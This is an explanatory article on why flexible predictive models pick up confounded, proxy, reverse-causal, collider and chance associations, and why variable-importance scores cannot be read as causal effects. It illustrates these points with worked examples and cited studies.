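# Why flexible predictive models learn non-causal associations, and what their variable importance can and cannot show

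## How does predicting an outcome differ from finding its causes?

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, and banks use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. A model can be very accurate without showing what would happen if someone changed one of those facts. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give the example of yellow fingertips, which may help predict gum disease because smoking both stains the fingers and harms the gums. Scrubbing off the stain does nothing for the gums.

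Machine-learning models learn many associations like this one. Researchers often ask which facts a model relied on most, hoping to learn something about causes. How much they can learn depends on what the model was trained to do.

### The target of training

A predictive model uses features, written X, to predict an outcome, written Y. The training set is a collection of past cases with both X and Y recorded. A loss measures how bad a prediction was. For numerical outcomes, the usual loss is squared error, (Y − f(X))², where f(X) is the model's prediction. Training means searching for a function f with a small average loss on the training set, in the hope that the loss will also be small on new cases.

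Squared error has a definite best answer, which Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, derives in two steps. Suppose first that there are no features and the model must predict the same number m for everybody. The expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(Y − m)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − m)²

The variance of Y does not depend on m, and the second part is zero when m equals the mean of Y, so the mean is the best guess. If three students have grades of 60, 70 and 80, predicting 70 for each of them gives an average squared error of 66.7. Predicting 75 gives 91.7, which is worse by exactly (75 − 70)² = 25. Now add a feature. The same argument applies separately to each group of cases that share a value x, and the best prediction for a group is its own mean:

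f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]

This is the conditional mean of Y given X. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 and 0, it is the probability of a yes.

The derivation makes no assumption about causes. Shalizi points out that the result holds whether the features cause the outcome, the outcome causes the features, or there is no causal relation between them. A feature is useful for prediction if the average outcome differs across its values, whatever the reason.

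### Observing a value and setting it

A causal question is about intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for setting a feature X to the value x from outside, while the rest of the process runs as before. E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome Y among cases that happen to have the value x, whereas E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average outcome if someone gave every case that value. The average causal effect of changing X from a to b is E[Y | do(X = b)] − E[Y | do(X = a)].

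Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, illustrate the gap with students' grades. Suppose that hours of study determine grades through the equation

Grade = α + β · Hours + ε

where ε stands for everything else that affects the grade and is unrelated to hours. The equation is structural, meaning that it describes how grades come about: if a student studies one more hour, for whatever reason, the grade rises by β on average. A teacher who has only the grades can turn the problem round and fit a regression that predicts hours from grades. The regression may predict well, but giving a student a few extra points does not change how long the student studied.

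Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Let α = 30 and β = 4, let hours have mean 10 and variance 4, let ε have mean 0 and variance 36, and let both follow a normal distribution. Grades then have mean 70 and variance 4² · 4 + 36 = 100. The covariance of hours and grades is 16, so the best prediction of hours rises by 16/100 = 0.16 for each point of grade, and

E[Hours | Grade = 80] = 10 + 0.16 · 10 = 11.6

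E[Hours | do(Grade = 80)] = 10

Knowing the grade cuts the mean squared error in predicting hours from 4 to 1.44, so the grade is an excellent predictor of hours, even though it has no causal effect on them.

The two quantities agree when we predict grades from hours. The expected grade is 78 both for a student who studied 12 hours and for one whose parents insisted on 12 hours. They agree only because ε is unrelated to hours. If keen students study longer and also get more out of each hour, students who chose to study 12 hours will do better than a random group made to do so.

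Even a better algorithm could not tell from these data which way the causation runs. A second school could have the same spread of grades, but with the grade coming first and determining how long a student then studies, through Hours = −1.2 + 0.16 · Grade + noise, where the noise has variance 1.44. The joint distribution of hours and grades is identical in the two schools, so any model trained at either one will predict 11.6 hours for a grade of 80. But raising a grade to 80 leads to an average of 11.6 hours of study in the second school, while in the first the average stays at 10. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026), a paper on estimating the effects of all features in a table at once, notes that in linear systems with normally distributed noise, observational data generally do not reveal the direction of causation. Other assumptions, such as noise that is not normal, can make the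 direction recoverable, but the analyst has to supply them.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, treats explanation and prediction as different tasks. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and the fitted function represents a causal mechanism. Predictive modelling uses a model or algorithm to predict new observations, and the fitted function captures an association. A researcher may fit the same regression to the same data for either purpose. Shmueli observes that social scientists mostly test causal theories with such association-based regressions and rely on the theory for the causal interpretation.

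Predicting an outcome and finding its causes are useful for different purposes. In *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, Schooling and Jones (2018) explain that risk prediction finds the people who need help, while causes are the things to act on. A clinic deciding whom to call in for a check-up can use yellow fingertips as a predictor, even though they don't cause disease.

### Four roles in a causal graph

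In a causal graph, each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, with no loops. Variables in these graphs commonly play four roles, and Bashir and colleagues illustrate each role with a graph about gum disease.

A confounder influences both a feature and the outcome, and so makes them associated:

bookshelves ← socioeconomic position → gum disease

People with more bookshelves have less gum disease, but giving people bookshelves would not make their gums healthier. People with more bookshelves tend to have more money and education, which bring them both more books and better dental care.

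A proxy has no effect of its own and predicts the outcome because it is associated with something that does:

yellow fingertips ← smoking → gum disease

This example has the same causal structure as the previous one. Smoking is the confounder, and stained fingers are a proxy for it, just as bookshelves are a proxy for socioeconomic position. Proxies are common because they are often easier to record than the causes behind them. Schooling and Jones note that risk models may include cheap, easily measured surrogates for causes.

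A mediator lies on the route from a cause to the outcome:

socioeconomic position → knowledge of oral hygiene → gum disease

Changing knowledge, the mediator, changes the outcome, and so does changing socioeconomic position, which is upstream of it. But if socioeconomic position affected the outcome only through knowledge, a model that already had knowledge as a feature would predict no better with socioeconomic position added.

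A collider is a common effect of two other variables:

poor plaque control → gum disease ← faulty immune response

Poor plaque control and a faulty immune response may be unrelated in the population at large, but they are related among patients with gum disease. If a patient has the disease despite keeping very clean teeth, a faulty immune response becomes a likely explanation. Plaque control would therefore be a useful feature in a model trained only on gum clinic patients to predict immune faults, even though cleaning one's teeth does not affect the immune system in this graph.

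*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* states that any variable that improves prediction is useful for prediction, whether it is a confounder, a mediator or a collider. The answer to a causal question depends on which of these roles each variable has, and the data alone do not show this. Bashir and colleagues concede that one could dispute their own last graph, since gum disease may itself make teeth harder to clean.

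### Fixed and flexible forms

Models also differ in the relations they can represent. A linear regression has a fixed form:

f(X) = b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₚXₚ

Fitting a linear regression with p predictors means choosing p + 1 coefficients, one for each predictor and one for the intercept. If grades rise steeply over the first ten hours of study and then level off, the regression still produces a straight line, and more data would only help estimate the best straight line more precisely.

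Boosted trees can fit curved relations. A decision tree splits the cases by a series of thresholds ("more than six hours?", "attended the lectures?") and predicts the average outcome in each final group. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The resulting function has many small steps and can approximate both curves and interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, applies a simple non-linear function after each layer, and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. With enough units, it can approximate almost any continuous relation. The term flexible model covers both.

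Making a model more flexible does not change what it estimates. *Learning in Function Spaces* (2026) describes neural networks and several other regression methods as approximations to the same conditional mean, each within its own family of functions. At the first school above, a flexible model with unlimited data would converge to 11.6 hours for a grade of 80, not 10.

The best predictor also need not be the true mechanism, even when every feature is a real cause, because more flexible models usually have higher variance. The expected error of a fitted model is the sum of irreducible noise, squared bias (how far the model is off on average over possible training sets) and variance (how much it changes from one training set to the next). In an example from Shalizi, the true relation is 1 + 0.01 · sin(100x), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are only 20 observations. A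 flat line at the sample mean has a typical error of 0.54 on new data, slightly less than the 0.55 for a fitted curve of the correct sine form. Shmueli concludes more generally that someone who wants to explain should mainly keep bias low, while someone who wants to predict may accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, contrasted two cultures in statistics. Statisticians in the data-modelling culture assume a form for the process behind the data and estimate its parameters. Those in the algorithmic culture treat that process as unknown and judge models by how accurately they predict. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and argued for wider use of the second, partly because conclusions from a badly chosen data model describe the model rather than nature.

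### Importance scores and the temptation to act on them

A flexible model has no short list of coefficients to read, so analysts summarise it with importance scores. Each score measures one feature's role in the model, or in its predictions, over a whole data set. A high score does not show that changing the feature would improve the outcome, though it is tempting to read it that way.

Researchers also interpret prediction models in general as if they showed causes. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields. Of the 47 that aimed at prediction, 14 (30%) interpreted their predictors causally, often by suggesting that patients change the modifiable ones. One paper with a dementia risk score concluded that a high body mass index was protective. A single reviewer classified most of the studies,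 so the exact share is uncertain, but the error is not rare. Ramspek and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model in which taking medication predicts death, which is not a reason for patients to stop taking their medicine.

Explanations of single predictions can also be misread as causal. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, describe a user who correctly sees which features contributed most to a prediction, but wrongly infers that raising a feature with a negative contribution would improve the outcome. They interviewed nine people about a model that scored credit-card applicants, and participants often filled in such missing information with their own assumptions. The sample is small, but published work contains causal misreadings too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists typical statements from applied papers, such as that one feature matters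 more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", and calls the causal reading a pervasive failure.

Flaxman and colleagues compared feature importance with causal effect in small simulated systems with known causal graphs. They trained boosted trees on each system and scored the features with TreeSHAP, a common importance method for trees.

| Feature | Graph | High importance? | Does changing it change Y? |
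|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause X | X → Y | Yes | Yes |
| Mediator M | X → M → Y | Yes | Yes |
| Upstream cause X | X → M → Y | No | Yes |
| Confounded feature X | X ← Z → Y, with Z in the model | No | No |
| Effect of the outcome X | Y → X | Yes | No |
| Collider C | X → C ← Y | Yes | No |

The collider and the effect of the outcome have high variable importance, but changing them would not change Y. The upstream cause has low importance because the mediator already contains all its information about Y, even though changing that cause would have a large effect on Y.

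## How does a feature with no effect come to predict the outcome?

A feature can predict an outcome without affecting it. The outcome may affect the feature, a third variable may affect both, the feature and the outcome may both influence who ends up in the data, or the association may be due to chance. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) lists these explanations alongside a true effect. A flexible model can also use a feature as a stand-in for causes that are themselves in the data.

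A trained model does not distinguish between these associations, and according to *Feature salience* (2026), neither do attribution methods applied to it. Griffith and colleagues point out that confounding and reverse causation can improve a prediction model, as long as new cases arise in the same way as the training cases.

### An unmeasured common cause

Suppose that doctors give larger doses of a drug to sicker patients, and that the drug does nothing. Let U be how ill a patient is on arrival, X the dose, and Y how ill the patient is a week later, all measured from their averages:

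X = U + e

Y = U + v

Here U, e and v are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The data contain X and Y but not U. The dose does not appear in the equation for Y, so changing it changes nothing. But a high dose is a sign of a high U. The variance of X is 2 and its covariance with Y is 1, so the slope of the best prediction is 1/2:

E[Y | X = x] = x/2

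E[Y | do(X = x)] = 0

Now let the drug work, and lower later illness by 0.2 for each unit of dose:

Y = U − 0.2X + v

The slope of the best prediction becomes 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. An analyst who read this slope as the drug's effect would conclude that the drug makes patients worse, when it helps them.

In this example, training on squared error moves the model away from the true effect. Predicting the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1.68. Predicting 0.3X reduces the error to 1.5, while predicting −0.2X, which uses the correct causal slope, raises it to 2.

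More data do not bring the estimated slope closer to the true value of −0.2. With 100 patients, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 and usually falls between 0.13 and 0.47. With 10,000 patients, it usually falls between 0.28 and 0.32, which excludes the true value even more firmly. A more flexible model would converge to the same line, 0.3x. If doctors raised doses steeply only for the sickest patients, the conditional mean would be curved. A flexible model would then fit the curve more closely than a straight line could, but the curve would still not be the effect of the dose.

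The size of the error depends on how strongly the hidden variable is related to the feature and to the outcome. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, compare a "long" regression, which includes the hidden variable, with a "short" one that omits it. When the feature enters the model linearly and everything else enters flexibly, the gap between the two slopes is

|long slope − short slope| = |ρ| · C_Y · C_X · S

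Each factor describes the variation left over once the measured features have explained what they can:

- C_Y is the square root of the share of the outcome's leftover variance that the hidden variable explains.
- C_X is √(R/(1 − R)), where R is the share of the feature's leftover variance that the hidden variable explains.
- S is the square root of the outcome's leftover variance divided by the feature's.
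- ρ is a correlation, and shows how systematically the errors about the feature and the errors about the outcome go together.

In the drug example, illness on arrival explains a third of the variance in Y that remains once the dose is known, and half the variance of the dose. The formula gives 1 · √(1/3) · 1 · √(1.5/2) = 0.5, which is the gap between −0.2 and 0.3.

Because of the factor S, adding measured features that explain the outcome reduces how large the error can be, but adding features that mainly explain the dose can make the error larger by shrinking the dose's leftover variance.

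A hidden common cause does not always bias a regression. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the example X = U² and Y = θX + U, where U is standard normal. U determines X and also affects Y directly. But for any value of X, U is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its direct contribution to Y averages to zero and the regression recovers the true effect θ.

Hidden variables also distort importance scores. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) proposes replacing a feature's single importance score with upper and lower bounds, given an assumed amount of hidden confounding.

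### A proxy for measured causes

If the hospital had recorded illness on arrival, a model could use it directly. In the version where the drug does nothing, the best prediction of Y would be U itself, and the dose would add no information. A trained model may still rely on the dose because of regularisation, any restriction or penalty that keeps a model simple to stop it fitting noise.

Ridge regression shows how this happens. It adds a penalty to the mean squared error, equal to a number λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Take a cause A and a proxy B, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and let the outcome be A plus noise. With unlimited data, the coefficients are:

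| Penalty λ | Coefficient of the cause A | Coefficient of the proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

In the last row, moving some of the weight to B cuts the sum of squared coefficients from 1 to 0.58. It raises the squared error by only 0.015, because B is strongly correlated with A. The penalised model therefore uses both features to predict the outcome, although B has no effect on it.

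Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They split each input into a core part, which determines the outcome apart from noise, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core. To measure a model's reliance on the spurious part, they replaced the core with an unrelated one and checked whether the model's output still varied with the original outcome. Linear regression without a penalty did not rely on the spurious part on average, but regression with a ridge penalty did. When there are enough cases for the number of features, the penalty that gives the lowest error on new cases lies in a range where this reliance is still rising as the penalty grows, so an analyst who tunes the penalty for accuracy will get a model that uses the spurious part.

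Large neural networks can rely on spurious features even without an explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a simplified network, with random fixed weights in its first layer and far more parameters than training cases, makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with a positive penalty. They also trained ordinary two-layer networks on images, and these networks still relied on spurious features when the penalty was close to zero.

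*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) reports a similar error in models that predict energy. The personnel variable had substantial importance in these models, though it had no causal link to energy and was confounded with size. The models predicted well on test data but answered what-if questions poorly. Boosted-tree models built to follow the causal graph relied on the two variables that did affect energy.

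### An effect of the outcome

Features that the outcome has influenced can predict it extremely well. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using only diagnostic billing codes from 422,534 admissions. The hospital finalises these codes after discharge. All three models reached an AUROC of about 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor about 97% of the time.

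The most important code was do-not-resuscitate status in the boosted trees and an encounter for palliative care in the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Doctors often enter these codes because they expect the patient to die, and deleting them from the record would not prevent any deaths. A do-not-resuscitate order may also affect survival, so its association with death can reflect that effect as well as the doctor's expectation. The code for brain death, which had an odds ratio of 113 in the logistic regression, is almost a restatement of the outcome.

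The code for superficial injury of the cornea ranked 17th in importance in the boosted trees. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians may record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable. If so, the code predicts survival because of how clinicians fill in records.

The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used the same hospital database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted events within the same admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnostic codes as features, despite warnings against this in both databases' documentation.

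*Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, defines label leakage as the use of predictors that derive from the outcome or lie causally downstream of it. In the public data sets it examined, a scoring rule turns questionnaire answers into the label. Many models use the same answers as features, so they mostly reconstruct that rule.

### Selection on a collider

An association can also come from how cases enter a data set. Griffith and colleagues describe a prestigious school that selects for academic and sporting ability, two traits with almost no correlation in the general population. Suppose the traits are independent and normally distributed, and the school admits the 10% of applicants with the highest combined scores. The correlation between the traits among its pupils is then −0.71. Sporting ability would therefore help predict grades at the school, just as plaque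 control helps predict immune faults among gum clinic patients.

Selection can also reverse a real effect. Griffith and colleagues consider a simplified version of early COVID-19 testing in the UK, in which only health workers and people with severe symptoms could get a test. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 health workers and 9,000 other people are infected, and that the illness is severe for 20% of the health workers and 10% of the others. The tested group then contains all 1,000 health workers, 200 of them severely ill, and 900 other people, all severely ill. Health work doubles the risk of severe illness in this example, but a model trained on the test records would predict a much lower risk for health workers than for others.

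Real studies have produced equally unstable results. Researchers used data from a symptom-tracking app to study whether ACE inhibitors, a group of blood-pressure drugs, made people more susceptible to COVID-19. Users of the drugs were twice as likely to report an infection based on symptoms, even after the researchers adjusted for age, weight and several illnesses. An earlier, smaller version of the data gave an odds ratio above four. Among people tested for COVID-19, however, the drugs appeared mildly protective. The researchers found that non-random participation was enough to explain the association, although this does not prove that the drugs had no effect.

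Collecting more cases in the same way does not remove these associations, but predictions can still work if the selection stays the same. Griffith and colleagues note that a model trained on people tested in London should work for people tested in the north-east of England, if testing follows the same rules there, but would do worse in the general population. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) argues that language models can also learn associations that arose only because of how the data set was assembled.

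### Chance

With enough features, some will correlate with the outcome by chance. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulated data sets with 60 cases and either 800 or 6,400 independent variables, and recorded the strongest correlation between the first variable and any of the others. This correlation was higher with 6,400 variables. By a standard approximation, the maximum is typically about 0.41 for 800 variables and 0.47 for 6,400. The best match among 6,400 irrelevant features would therefore appear to explain about 22% of the variance in the outcome, but would explain none in new cases.

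Combining features makes the problem worse. A linear regression with 50 irrelevant features and 100 cases will explain about half the variance in its training data. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derived how strong the best chance fit is likely to be, so that researchers can check whether the fit they found is stronger. The likely strength depends on the number of cases, the number of candidate features and how many of them the method selects.

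Chance associations shrink as the sample grows. With 10,000 cases, the strongest of 800 chance correlations would typically be about 0.03. Testing on new cases also exposes them, but it does not expose associations that come from a common cause, reverse causation, or selection that works the same way in the new cases.

### A simulated subscription business

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, presents an example that combines several of these routes. A company wants to predict which customers will renew a subscription. The data describe 10,000 simulated customers, so every true effect is known.

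The company can see eight features of each customer: the discount offered, ad spending, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, other interactions, and the state of the regional economy. It cannot see how much the customer needs the product or how many bugs the customer actually met. The program sets the log-odds of renewal, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a renewal probability p, to 7 times the following score:

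0.18 · need + 0.08 · usage + 0.1 · economy + 0.05 · discount − 0.0025 · bugs met + 0.005 · sales calls + 0.015 · interactions + 0.1/(0.25 + t/4) + 0 · ad spending − 0.4 + noise

Here t is the time since the last upgrade. The program then draws at random whether each customer renews.

The model was trained on the eight visible features with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Each tree could make at most two splits in a row, and training stopped once further trees no longer improved predictions on held-out customers. SHAP then divided each prediction among the features. The true effects came from running the generating program again with one feature fixed at a chosen value for everybody, which is the operation do(X = x).

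The three most important features were discount, ad spending and bugs reported. The model was wrong about the effects of all three, but right about the economy:

| Feature | In the top three? | Association in the model | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Yes | Negative | Small and positive |
| Ad spending | Yes | Positive | None |
| Bugs reported | Yes | Positive | None |
| Economy | No | Positive | Positive, and close to the model's |

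The sales team gives larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. In the program, a customer with a need of −1 gets an average discount of 31%, and one with a need of +1 gets 19%. This difference in need lowers the first customer's log-odds of renewal by 2.52, while the larger discount raises them by only 0.04. Customers with large discounts therefore renew less often, even though the discount itself helps. As in the drug example, the hidden common cause is need.

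The number of bugs a customer reports does not appear in the renewal equation. Customers who need the product more use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they also report a larger share of them. Running into a bug slightly lowers the chance of renewal, but one extra point of need raises it as much as 72 bugs lower it. A customer who reports many bugs probably needs the product, so the model predicts renewal.

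The company spends more on ads for active customers and for those who upgraded recently, and both usage and recent upgrades promote renewal. For most customers, ad spending is between 90% and 99% of the usage figure. It rises by 1 if the customer upgraded less than two time units ago, and by another 1 if the upgrade was less than one unit ago. A single split at an ad spending of 1 separates all the recent upgraders from everyone else, and splits below 1 sort the remaining customers roughly by usage. A small tree can therefore use ad spending alone where it would otherwise need both usage and time since upgrade.

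This error would be the hardest of the three to notice. An analyst who reads that bug reports keep customers loyal will suspect a problem, but the claim that advertising keeps them loyal seems reasonable. Dillon and colleagues remark that the company might discover the mistake only after raising its ad budget and seeing no extra renewals.

The program draws the state of the economy independently of the customer's need, usage and everything else about them, so comparing customers in strong economies with the others gives the effect of the economy alone. The ranking is still misleading, because discount was in the top three and the economy, which has a larger effect, was not. Moving from the worst economy to the best raises a 50% chance of renewal to 67%, while moving from no discount to the maximum discount of 50% raises it only to 54%.

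### Errors that more data removes, and errors that it does not

The errors about discounts and bug reports would remain even if the company had billions of customers to train on. Among customers who match on all the other visible features, those with larger discounts need the product less on average, so the best possible prediction from the visible features depends on the discount.

The error about ad spending is different, because the data include both causes of ad spending, usage and the last upgrade. Once these are known, ad spending varies only by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99 that is unrelated to renewal. The best possible prediction therefore does not depend on ad spending, and a flexible model would approach that prediction if the analyst relaxed the regularisation as the data grew. If the regularisation stayed fixed, some of the error could remain even with unlimited data,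 as it does in the ridge table above. Double machine learning, which adjusts explicitly for measured confounders, found no evidence of an ad effect in the same 10,000 customers, but its estimate of the discount's effect was still wrong.

Even ten thousand customers provide little information about what ad spending does on its own, because two customers with the same upgrade date and a usage of 0.5 can differ in ad spending by at most 0.045.

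This problem is known as regularisation-induced confounding. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* and demonstrated the problem in linear regression. In one simulation, with 1,000 cases per data set, a treatment had a true effect of 0.1, and one of 51 measured control variables was strongly correlated with the treatment. Ordinary regression estimated the effect almost exactly right on average. Shrinking the control variables' coefficients towards zero made the estimate 0.048 too high, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 35% of the time. Because the treatment's own coefficient was not shrunk, the model attributed to the treatment part of what the controls should have explained.

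In a tree model, a feature can replace a complicated combination of its causes. Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, simulated 250 patients whose heart distress jumps when one blood-pressure reading exceeds another. Doctors usually prescribe a drug to these patients. A tree can split on only one feature at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate the diagonal boundary where the two readings are equal, but one split on the drug separates the two groups fairly well. The drug's true effect was −1, and the model's estimate was off by 0.27 on average, even though the data included every confounder. Adding each patient's estimated probability of receiving the drug as a feature reduced the error to 0.14.

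Errors of this kind shrink with more data. In another simulation from the same paper by Hahn and colleagues, where the true effect was 3 and the outcome depended on the features in a curved way, the typical error of the standard tree model fell from 0.84 with 250 cases to 0.31 with 500. A linear model with interactions did not improve (1.77 and 1.76) because it could not represent the curve with any number of cases. Flexible models do not always improve this quickly. *Understanding the Distributional Aspects of Microcredit Expansions* (2020) warns that the bias from neglected confounders generally disappears very slowly, which can invalidate the usual confidence intervals.

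In practice, an analyst rarely knows whether all the important causes are in the data. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, could check, because they had 663 randomised advertising experiments from Facebook, with about 7.9 billion observations of users. They set the control groups aside and tried to recover each campaign's effect by comparing users who saw the ad with eligible users who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features with deep neural networks, using double machine learning and an older matching method. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage increase in an action that the ads caused:

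| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods did better in experiments with more users, so limited data may explain part of the error. But Gordon and colleagues see the failure as more a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook chooses who sees an ad through rapid auctions, and does not keep most of the information that determines their results. The missing information acts like the hidden need for the product in the subscription example, and a better model of the recorded features cannot replace it.

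*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, uses 2,226 advertising experiments to train a model that predicts the measured effect of a whole campaign. On campaigns outside the training data, the model explained 88% of the variation in extra conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for the industry's usual method of crediting the last ad clicked. Some of its features would be invalid controls in a causal model, but this model can use them because randomisation has already isolated the effect it learns to predict.

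## Which predictive features does training favour, and when do they fail?

Training data often contain several sets of features that predict the outcome about equally well. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model can tell the animals apart by their bodies or by the ground under them, and either method works on new photographs that follow the same pattern.

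Suppose two features A and B, each with mean 0 and variance 1, are always equal in the training data, and the outcome equals A at every site. The prediction w · A + (1 − w) · B is then perfect in training for every weight w, so no amount of data from the training site can show which weight to choose. If B is unrelated to A at a new site, the mean squared error there is 2(1 − w)², which is 0 for a model that uses only A and 2 for a model that uses only B.

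### Equally accurate models that use different features

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that are equally accurate on held-out cases from the same source. They trained several models repeatedly, changing only an arbitrary choice each time, and then tested the resulting models on a different kind of data.

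Underspecification affects linear models as well as flexible ones. Polygenic risk scores, for example, are linear models that predict a trait from genetic variants. Many variants are almost perfectly correlated, so analysts group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from these groups. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their accuracy varied much more for non-British participants. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, so the best score for British participants was not reliably good for the others.

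For neural networks, the arbitrary choice was the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other random steps of training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They also analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one trained copy, could triple that copy's error while barely changing another's.

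Sometimes the most accurate model for the training data has to use a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored the ink would be less accurate on the training data. Retraining with another random seed does not fix this. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, there is an equally accurate model that does not use the shortcut, but ordinary test accuracy cannot distinguish it from one that does.

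### Penalties and greedy splits

When several combinations of features fit the data about equally well, the training method determines which one the model uses. A ridge penalty spreads weight over correlated features, which is why the proxy in the earlier table got a coefficient of 0.23.

*Causal Regularization* (2019) nevertheless recommends stronger penalties for causal models than would be best for predictive accuracy. This makes sense if a confounder is missing from the data. In the earlier drug example, the data omitted illness on arrival, and the fitted slope was 0.3 while the true effect was −0.2. A ridge penalty of λ = 1 would lower the slope to 0.2, closer to the truth, although no penalty would make it negative. But if the cause is in the data, a stronger penalty moves weight from the cause to its proxies. The right amount of regularisation therefore depends on which causes are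 missing, and we can't determine that from predictive accuracy.

Standard decision trees also favour some features because they choose splits greedily. At each step, the tree picks the split that most reduces the error immediately, without checking which later splits that choice will require. Suppose a café sells 100 bowls of soup on a warm, dry day, 10 more if it is cold and 10 more if it is wet. Half the days are cold and, independently, half are wet. The owner folds away the terrace chairs whenever it is cold or wet, but this does not affect soup sales.

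The variance of sales is 50. A first split on cold or on wet removes 25, but a first split on the chairs removes 33.3, so the tree starts with the chairs. After a second split in each group, a variance of 12.5 remains, whereas a tree that split on cold and then on wet would have predicted sales exactly. Boosting can correct the error with later trees, but the chairs stay in the model, much as ad spending did in the subscription simulation.

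### Simple features first

Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by gradually adjusting their weights, tends to find simple functions before complicated ones. This is called simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity bias with artificial data in which they controlled each feature's complexity. In a simple feature, one cut-off separates the two classes. In a complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands along a line, so a model needs four or six cut-offs. Every feature could be used on its own to classify every case correctly.

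To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with values from other cases chosen at random. Scrambling the one simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Scrambling all the complex features had no effect on the predictions, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, and did when the researchers removed the simple one.

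A simpler version of the problem with three bands shows why this happens. One class fills the middle band and the other fills both outer bands, so the banded feature has the same average in both classes. Early in training, the updates to its weights therefore mostly cancel out, while the weights on the simple feature grow quickly. Once the simple feature classifies nearly every case correctly, few errors remain to drive further learning. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer ends up relying almost entirely on the simple feature in this setting.

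The bias can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In another experiment, the simple feature was noisy and could predict only 95% of cases correctly, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks ignored the complex features and scored about 95% on test cases. They scored above 98% on the training cases, so they had evidently memorised many of the noisy cases instead of learning to use the complex features. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem.

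Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with images constructed by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that early studies relied on constructed data sets because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and it gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that the bias can cause unequal accuracy between groups when one group's cases are harder for the model to learn, even if the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut.

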